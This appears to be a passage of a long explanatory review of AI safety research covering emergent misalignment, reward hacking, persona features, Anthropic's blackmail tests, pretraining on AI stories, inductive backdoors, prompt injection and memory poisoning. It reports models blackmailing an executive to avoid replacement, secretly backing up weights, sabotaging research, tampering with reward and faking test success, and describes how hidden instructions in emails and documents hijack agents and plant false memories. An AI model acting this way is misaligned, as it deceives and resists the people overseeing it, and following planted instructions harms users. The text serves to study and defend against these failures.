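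Researchers call the permission an inoculation prompt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives an example of a permissive prompt, which asks the model to reward hack at every opportunity "because this will help us understand our environments better", and of a forbidding one, which states that "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such hacks. The explanation resembles the one for the teaching control. A model that cheats despite the prohibition is learning to be the kind of system the prohibition describes, whereas with permission it is following instructions. Anthropic uses permissive wording when training Claude, as a backstop for cheats that the company fails to notice.

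### A character that fits the examples

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that training shifts the model towards a persona, a consistent character with its own values and tone. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many sorts of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code could then make a malicious character more prominent, which fits all 6,000 examples at once, instead of teaching the model a separate fact about bad code from each. That character's values would also affect the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as marriage, money and world domination.

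Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with a direction that can be strengthened or weakened. From 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after training on bad examples, and found ten that strongly affected the model's behaviour. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because of the kind of text that activates it. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. The feature was active in every misaligned model the team examined.

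The written reasoning of some models supports the same conclusion. Wang's team at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Before this training, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to AntiGPT. The model had no bad answers to copy, because it received only a single score for each answer it gave. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

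*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) extended this work to four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the team searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the misaligned persona comes partly from fiction.

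These experiments show that a direction inside the model can cause the behaviour. Calling the direction a persona is an interpretation based on the text that activates it. Independently fine-tuned models develop similar directions, and a direction taken from one can suppress misalignment in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that this does not establish that the same internal components produce the behaviour in each model.

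### Other explanations

The loss of safety training does not seem to fully explain emergent misalignment, although the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning simply wears this training away and exposes what was underneath. Betley's team found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained before the fine-tuning, so it had no safety training to lose. Wang's team found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o trained without safety data as in the normal version. The control models complied with harmful requests, as one would expect if their safety training had eroded, but they were not broadly hostile.

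*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the persona explanation as vague. It raises the possibility that the spread follows from how similarly the original model already represents the training examples and the test questions, in which case it would be predictable and hardly emergent. It also cites Soligo and colleagues' argument that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Neither idea seems to rule out personas. A model might represent insecure code and cruel advice similarly because it associates both with the same character, and that association could also make general misalignment easier to induce.

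For models that learn to cheat, reward-seeking is a more serious alternative to the explanation that training gives them a villainous character. OpenAI describes a reward-seeking model as one that forms a picture of whatever is grading it and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or pursue it to protect some other aim. Reward-seeking would explain why a model trained on hackable tasks cheats on others.

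In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published the strongest evidence for this explanation in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained "Hacker-Opus", a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 real training tasks they knew could be hacked. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers made clear that a grader would score the result. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or pursuit of reward beyond the current task.

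This is quite different from the behaviour MacDiarmid's team reported, although both models learned to cheat on Anthropic's own tasks. Hacker-Opus had something more like a goal, since it used various means to get a high score, but it pursued that goal only where it saw a score to get. The insecure-code models were hostile in far more situations and showed less sign of pursuing a goal.

### How coherent is the hostility?

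Betley's team describes their models' behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommends a hitman in one answer and praises Nazis in the next is not obviously trying to achieve anything. In most of these answers the model is also talking rather than acting. Even at a 20% rate of hostile answers, it answers the same questions acceptably most of the time.

The hostility also depends on superficial features of the prompt. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in all the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. Dubiński's team trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time, respectively, when told to answer with a Python string. The team also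 trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish dishes. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The researchers suggest that a model can learn conditional personas and switch between them in response to small cues.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and questions how robust the phenomenon is. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to correct it almost immediately, but this quick correction depended largely on a difference in the length of the answers. After the experimenters removed that difference, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly, and they found only limited evidence of a stable internal change. This is hard to reconcile with a firmly adopted character, though it fits a character that training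 can easily strengthen or weaken.

Some of the models have shown what looks like self-preservation. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models fine-tuned on examples of low-stakes cheating. Some went on to discuss subjugating humanity, and some tried to avoid deletion by secretly backing up their weights, though nobody had trained them to protect themselves. Together with the lie about goals in the Anthropic study, this is the closest emergent misalignment comes to a science-fiction machine that resists human control. But the attempts occurred among many other kinds of bad behaviour, as one would expect from a model playing a rogue AI, and they do not show a drive that persists across situations.

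### Replications

The insecure code result has held up across many models and kinds of bad advice. Wang's team produced the same effect with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than almost comically wrong advice.

The cheating result is less dependable. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce it with open models from the Olmo family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the misalignment varied. Misalignment averaged 6.4% across six tests in the most affected model trained with hints in its instructions, and 12.8% in the most affected model trained on documents about cheating. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague to get its own role expanded. One model framed the colleague 65% of the time.

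Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of hackable tasks without telling them about any cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and once replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Adding instructions that called cheating "profoundly unsafe" did not make them misaligned either, contrary to Anthropic's finding.

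Both models did become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a character. They also suggest that documents about reward hacking might lead a model to represent reward hacking as a single trait and link it with malice. A commenter on their post said that several other attempts to get misalignment from cheating had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published record makes the effect look more common than it is.

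Jose and Stastny (September 2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did find a clear effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model became more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others. Giving it permission to cheat lowered its misalignment scores to about the level of models that had never cheated. Golechha's team had found no measurable benefit from permission, possibly because their models had less misalignment to prevent.

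### Repairs and their limits

Permission to cheat seems to work when it is in the instructions during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn beforehand that cheating was acceptable. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended this view in debates. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36.

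The researchers think that pretraining had already led the model to associate cheating with bad character, and that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without removing that association. A different set of documents, which associated cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, worked as intended, and the model reasoned that way more often after it learned to cheat. It seems easier to add a new association than to remove an old one, at least with this model and this amount of training.

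Inoculation prompts can also become unintended triggers for the behavior they are meant to contain, much like backdoors. Some of these prompts tell the model to be bad, rather than just permitting bad behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well by default, but became misaligned again when told "You are evil". Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could have the same effect. They took the data Evans's group had used to make GPT-4.1 answer as Hitler on cue, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when given no instruction. When given the training instruction, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models given the same instruction but trained without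 it. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

Training a model on its own answers or including written reasoning reduces this problem, but neither removes it reliably. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two sizes of a Qwen model, the prompts that brought the behaviour back were those that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, whether or not the wording was similar. This result may help developers find the remaining triggers.

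Repairing a model afterwards has similar limits. Wang's team found that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński's team used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompt looked like code, although the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.41%. Deleting bad examples before training can also fail. When *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) removed 151 of the 605 examples of cheating used to train a Qwen model, the model cheated just as much. The paper favours replacing bad answers with correct ones. Its cheating model never became broadly misaligned.

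### Corruption from inside the training process

An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data could exploit emergent misalignment by including code with security holes, which a filter looking for hostile statements would miss. Dubiński's team found misaligned answers to code-like prompts even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Betley's team trained a version of the model that was hostile only when a trigger word appeared. The attacker would have limited control over the result, because the examples make the model misaligned but hardly determine what it does.

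A model can also learn to cheat without an attacker. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that if 1% of the examples a student model copies from another model contain cheating, the student can learn to cheat and will do so again in later reinforcement learning. Faulty training tasks can also teach cheating. Anthropic's own review found problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of its reinforcement learning tasks, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month.

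Such work may be helping. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in tests by the startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers had rates above 10%. Less cheating should mean fewer chances for this kind of misalignment to develop. But a low rate in a finished model does not show what its training rewarded. A developer who finds a hostile model also cannot conclude that an outsider made it hostile.

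## Stories about AI in the training data, and the blackmail tests

Developers train language models on web text that includes decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers, and essays and research papers warning that real ones might. Vetter's team found stories of this kind when they searched for text that activates a model's misaligned persona. If a model learns how an AI behaves from these stories, they are an outside influence that requires no attacker. Much of the debate about this idea concerns *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which models facing replacement blackmailed an executive.

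### The blackmail tests

In the main scenario, the model played Alex, an agent that handled email at a fictional company and had the goal of serving American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was moving to a global strategy and would replace Alex at 5 p.m. It also learned that Kyle, the executive carrying out the replacement, was having an affair. Alex could accept the replacement or try to stop it by blackmailing Kyle over the affair, and Anthropic had deliberately left few other options.

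Anthropic tested 16 models. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. According to iAfrica, the rates in adapted versions of the test were 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

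The models' written reasoning often suggested instrumental self-preservation, in which survival is a means to another goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model acknowledges that using the affair could count as blackmail but goes ahead, reasoning that decommissioning would permanently end its ability to serve American interests.

Anthropic also varied the two pressures on the model, the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Either alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour, according to VentureBeat. All 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's direction conflicted with their goal, even with no threat of replacement. Some models blackmailed executives to avoid being replaced by a better model, even when it had the same goal. Their usual justifications, according to The Decoder,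 included distrust of the new model and a belief that their own survival was good for the company.

Smaller models seem to need both pressures to resort to blackmail. A 2026 rerun, *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, found that with both, Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%. With only one pressure, the highest rate was 1%, and with neither it was zero.

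Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov's team, reports a blackmail rate of zero on the original test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios built like the test, so its score is weak evidence of a general improvement. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on them and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

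New scenarios still bring out other misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six companies. In one scenario, the model was a research agent that had objected to its team's plan to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did so in a total of 200 runs. Models much more often interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they had searched for scenarios that produce failures. In this scenario the model was defending another system rather than itself.

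### A learned character or a leading script

One explanation for the blackmail is that the model was acting out a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the persona explanation of emergent misalignment to AI assistants in general. It treats the assistant users talk to as a character, called the Assistant, that post-training selects and refines. Early in post-training, the model learns that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on descriptions of AI behavior in its training text. Many of these descriptions come from fiction, where the Terminator and HAL 9000 are prominent examples.

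Marks and his co-authors got their most vivid evidence by starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard example of a runaway AI's goal. Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model had probably picked a goal that a scheming AI would have in a story. Marks and his co-authors are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and they leave open whether the underlying model could have aims of its own.

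Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the term self-fulfilling misalignment for the possibility that text predicting bad behaviour by AI helps cause it. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. Turner notes that observed misbehaviour matches earlier predictions suspiciously well, but the predictions may have been right, or researchers may look only for what they expect. The clearest case so far involves research rather than fiction. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's experiments, whose transcripts were on the public web. Anthropic needed extra measures to remove the persona.

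Critics of the blackmail tests object that the scenario was written like a story and invited blackmail. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Lynch's account of how the team went through hundreds of prompts, adding details such as an unreachable chief executive and colleagues who had already pleaded without success, until blackmail looked like the only option. The blogger nostalgebraist called the work "deeply, offensively unserious". Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who later said the aim was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.

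Under both the objection and the character explanation, the model was continuing a story. Hubinger, who defended the tests, also attributed much of the behaviour to the model's tendency to predict what comes next, but argued that a model should refuse to blackmail people even in a situation that looks fictional. The main disagreement is over how much the behaviour depends on this particular script.

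If the script is mainly responsible, a more ordinary scenario should produce little scheming, and models should blackmail most when they think the situation is invented. If a learned character is responsible, the behaviour should persist when the script changes, but training on different text about AI should alter it. A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article proposed a third explanation, that fictional machines resist being turned off because doing so is sensible for anything with a goal, and real ones would work this out without stories. On that view, changing the stories would make little difference, and a model should accept a successor it expects to pursue the same goal.

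The evidence from varying the scenario is mixed. Prompts the team had tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded it was in a test. If the model were playing along with fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test, though a model that suspects a test may also behave well to satisfy the testers.

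Nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier, and was surprised that Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, although it rarely used blackmail. Much of the scheming seemed to depend on one line in the instructions, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the original scenario produced blackmail even without that line. Some models' resistance to a successor with the same goal is only limited evidence against the science fiction writer's explanation, because some of those models wrote that they did not trust the successor.

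### Pretraining on different stories

A more direct test of the character explanation is to change only what a model learns about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about machines like HAL 9000. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model, and considered the bad option but chose the good one in those given to the other.

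The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always one that would help with many possible goals. The invented documents covered only one of the two groups of situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

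| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations the documents covered | Situations they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to make a model predict worse behaviour from an AI assistant, since removing it lowered the rate in both groups. However, the filter removed research and news as well as fiction, so the result can't be attributed to science fiction specifically. The ordinary model and the one with extra bad stories were close to having no preference, since random guessing would give 50%. The extra bad stories made no difference in situations they had not covered. The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations.

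Post-training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After post-training, the model trained on bad stories throughout also behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. However, bad stories added only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in bad behaviour.

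The models were small and chose between two written options, and the team ran each kind of pretraining only once. The good stories also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned it on narrow bad examples.

It is unclear how early the good examples need to come. Tice's team got most of the benefit by adding them in the last tenth of pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage in starting at the beginning. They inserted short first-person comments by a well-behaved assistant into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, a 3-billion-parameter model that saw the comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than one that saw them only at the end. The gap was about 4 points for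 a smaller model with less training. Late comments did not improve choices in the dilemmas, but they did make the model harder to trick into harmful answers. The studies may disagree because they used different kinds of text. Tice's invented documents described AI systems making the sort of choice being tested, while Minder's comments mostly discussed ordinary web pages.

### Where Anthropic thinks the blackmail came from

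In May 2026 Kutasov's team published Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail. They now think the behaviour came largely from pretraining and that post-training failed to remove it, rather than accidentally rewarding it. When they ran a reduced version of the post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so this training was too weak to remove the behaviour but was not its source. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training had been ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. The team believes that when the model had to act as an agent in a tense situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

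A test that varied the AI's name supports this account. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Post-training had apparently tied good behaviour more to the character Claude than to AI systems in general.

The team then trained models on fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Combined with documents about the constitution, they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team wrote many of the stories to show a character with good "mental health", able to set boundaries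 and stay calm. They do not know whether that matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would be enough.

Teaching the model reasons for acting well worked better than teaching it the right action alone. When the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, average misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Similar examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the model only advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, matched this result. If the model had merely learned from stories that a threatened AI acts like a villain, it might be expected to need training on examples of threatened AIs, but it improved without them.

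Kutasov's team calls science fiction the "most likely" source of the model's expectations about AI. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments only show that good stories reduce the blackmail, which could happen wherever the bad expectations came from. Nobody has trained a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail Kyle. The model could also have learned the behavior from safety research and news reports about AI systems that scheme, or from the many human characters in fiction who use a secret to save their jobs.

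### Human characters and the Terminator

Stories about people can change an AI assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A second experiment trained Kimi K2.6 on stories in which the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, though the helper never mentioned it and gave good advice. The model became less likely to choose spreadsheet work.

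The model picked up traits more readily from characters who resembled an AI assistant, such as helpful people, than from dismissive ones. If the same is true of fictional machines, HAL 9000 would be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL acts like a courteous, competent assistant until the crew plan to disconnect him.

The Terminator can still strongly influence a model when something in the prompt points to him. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Evans's group fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that fit the protective Terminator of the later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model switched to the goals of that film's killer Terminator, the opposite of those it was trained on. The group calls this an inductive backdoor because the model works out both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already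 knows. Unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, it needs no examples of the bad behaviour, so a filter searching the fine-tuning data for hostile content would have found nothing.

Marks and colleagues describe a similar but harmless result, in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. In both cases, a small amount of data led the model to draw on much more knowledge from pretraining. The Terminator experiment combines a concealed trigger with a villain's goal from science fiction, but researchers designed the data to produce that combination.

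### Whether the influence is hidden, or from outside

Outsiders wrote the stories about rebellious machines, but developers chose to train on the web knowing it contained such stories. No one concealed anything, but developers missed the stories' effect. If Kutasov's team is right, Anthropic neither intended nor noticed that Claude 4 was learning from fiction how an AI under threat behaves, and it took about a year to trace the blackmail to pretraining. The influence was hidden in that limited sense. It is much less hidden for newer models, whose developers can test for it and add stories of their own.

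Some people outside the AI companies now write with this effect in mind. Transformer mentions a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" that would produce stories of benevolent AI, and Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of such stories from an outside group in some of their experiments. An attacker could instead spread stories of malevolent AI, but Tice's team considers this a modest risk, since such stories had a small effect and there are simpler ways to corrupt a model. The team used about 5 billion tokens of invented text in pretraining, thousands of times as much as the 250 documents that were enough for Souly's gibberish backdoor. An attacker could more easily produce the 100 stories used in the insult experiment, but those were in a fine-tuning set, which is harder for an outsider to reach than the web.

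Developers could also filter out stories and papers about misbehaving AI, or label them as bad examples during pretraining. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI security, favours filtering out discussions of security measures. A misaligned model would then have to work out for itself how to evade them, and might make mistakes that people can catch. Filtering seems less useful for shaping a model's general expectations about AI. Tice's team found that good stories about AI worked about as well whether the training data kept its ordinary discussion of AI or had most of it removed.

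## Instructions hidden in an agent's prompt and memory

Planted data, narrow fine-tuning and stories about AI all change a model's weights during training. Text in a trained model's context, which is all the input it has at a given moment, can also redirect the model without changing its weights. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into material that a model will read during a task, and the model follows it as if an authorised person had given it. In Anthropic's example, an email contains hidden text asking for a month of internal messages. An agent asked to summarise the inbox reads the hidden text and may forward the messages.

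### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and any web page it opens as one sequence of tokens, whereas conventional software can keep its instructions apart from its data. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that nothing in the architecture separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Developers therefore tag each piece of text with its source and train models to treat documents as information rather than orders, so the separation is only as reliable as that training.

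Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models distinguish user messages from tool output. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise which tag surrounded a passage. They then labelled real user messages as tool output. In four open models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that these messages came from a user, so the way the text was written affected the result more than its label did.

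The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. The researchers put one unauthorised command into web pages, framed in 212 different ways, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like a user's words, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like them. This result is only a correlation, but a second experiment changed the style directly, using attacks that imitated a model's own written reasoning. Rephrasing these attacks in a different style while keeping the argument cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments had worked about as well as plausible ones, so the models were apparently not evaluating the arguments.

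### What changes when the agent has a memory

An ordinary injection loses its effect when the conversation ends. But many assistants now keep notes on their users and past tasks, and copy some of these notes into the context of later conversations. If an injected instruction gets into the notes, it comes back without further action by the attacker. Researchers call this memory poisoning. The assistant may also give the instruction more authority than before, because it now looks like the assistant's own record of what the user wants. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes an agent called Hermes that loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session.

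In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) followed such an attack from the first document to the later conversation. They took news articles, court cases, computer code and other documents, and added a hidden passage meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. They then had six models answer an ordinary question about each document. The simulated attacker could not see the user's stored memories or take part in later conversations.

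In 500 of the 700 tests, the false memory was about the user's opinions or circumstances, such as a preference for a brand, distrust of a competitor, a political position or an invented illness. In the other 200, it was a supposed requirement that would lead an agent to leak data, weaken a system's security, introduce errors into its work or spread malicious content to other people.

The team then put false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it managed its own notes, and how often having that memory in the context affected the model's behaviour.

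| Model | Saved: opinion or personal fact | Saved: harmful action | Opinion or fact used, related request | Action taken or tried, related request | Action taken or tried, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% | 17% |
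| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% | 11% |

False opinions and personal facts rarely affected unrelated conversations (0 to 6%). Pulipaka's team explains the difference by what it calls contextual assimilation. A false memory works best when it resembles the background information an assistant is supposed to use, because the model can then act on it while apparently doing what the user asked. An irrelevant memory is easier to ignore and less likely to reach the model. When a separate model chose which memories to show, it picked the false one for 90 to 98% of related requests and 3 to 18% of unrelated ones. A common alternative, which always returns the stored notes closest in meaning to the request, picked the harmful-action memories almost every time, even for unrelated requests.

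For related requests, the full attack, in which an assistant saves, retrieves and uses a false memory, succeeded in 41 to 74% of the tests on opinions and facts and in 3 to 66% of those on actions. The researchers also tried 25 attacks that had already succeeded on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 cases.

Each of these tests involved one later conversation. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long series of tasks, each with a fresh context, so that only the memory carried over. The researchers inserted an instruction once, into something the agent read during the first task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8 to 21% of the later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems it used. When the researchers tailored the instruction to each system, the range was 9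 to 46%. The agent sometimes saved what it had done as a new memory, which added more copies of the instruction alongside the original.

The attack worked less often when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one memory system it never did. But with the most affected system, the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45% of the series of tasks. An assistant may therefore be harder to poison after months of use than when it is new, although the attack would have more chances to succeed. According to ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, security researchers have done most of the poisoning so far, and attackers do not yet use the method widely.

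### How well the defences work

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. On a newer benchmark from the same security firm, Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds against Claude Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time, according to Anthropic's technical report on the model. The rate for the best model from another company was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

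A benchmark of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. In Anthropic's later report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had practised on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 against Fable 5.1. Adding probes that check incoming text for injections reduced this to 18. Only about 2% of individual attempts got past the probes. A real attacker could seldom practise on the exact task or try 200 times unnoticed, but one who sends the same email to thousands of people does not need a high success rate.

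Training on more examples of attacks does not reliably help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which such training made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. This fits the view of Ye's team that current models mostly recognise familiar attacks and do not track where text came from.

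Defences for memory have a similar weakness. Pulipaka's team gave the models an automatically refined instruction not to follow instructions in documents to save memories, which cut the rate at which they saved false opinions and facts to 6.2% or less in all six models. When the team adapted the attack to it, the rate rose to 64.6% for Kimi and above 20% for DeepSeek, but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. Marking documents as untrusted, with a strict reminder, kept the rate below 5% in four models, but DeepSeek still saved 79% of the false memories and GPT-5.4 saved 70%. Labels can evidently work in some models, despite the confusion that Ye's team measured.

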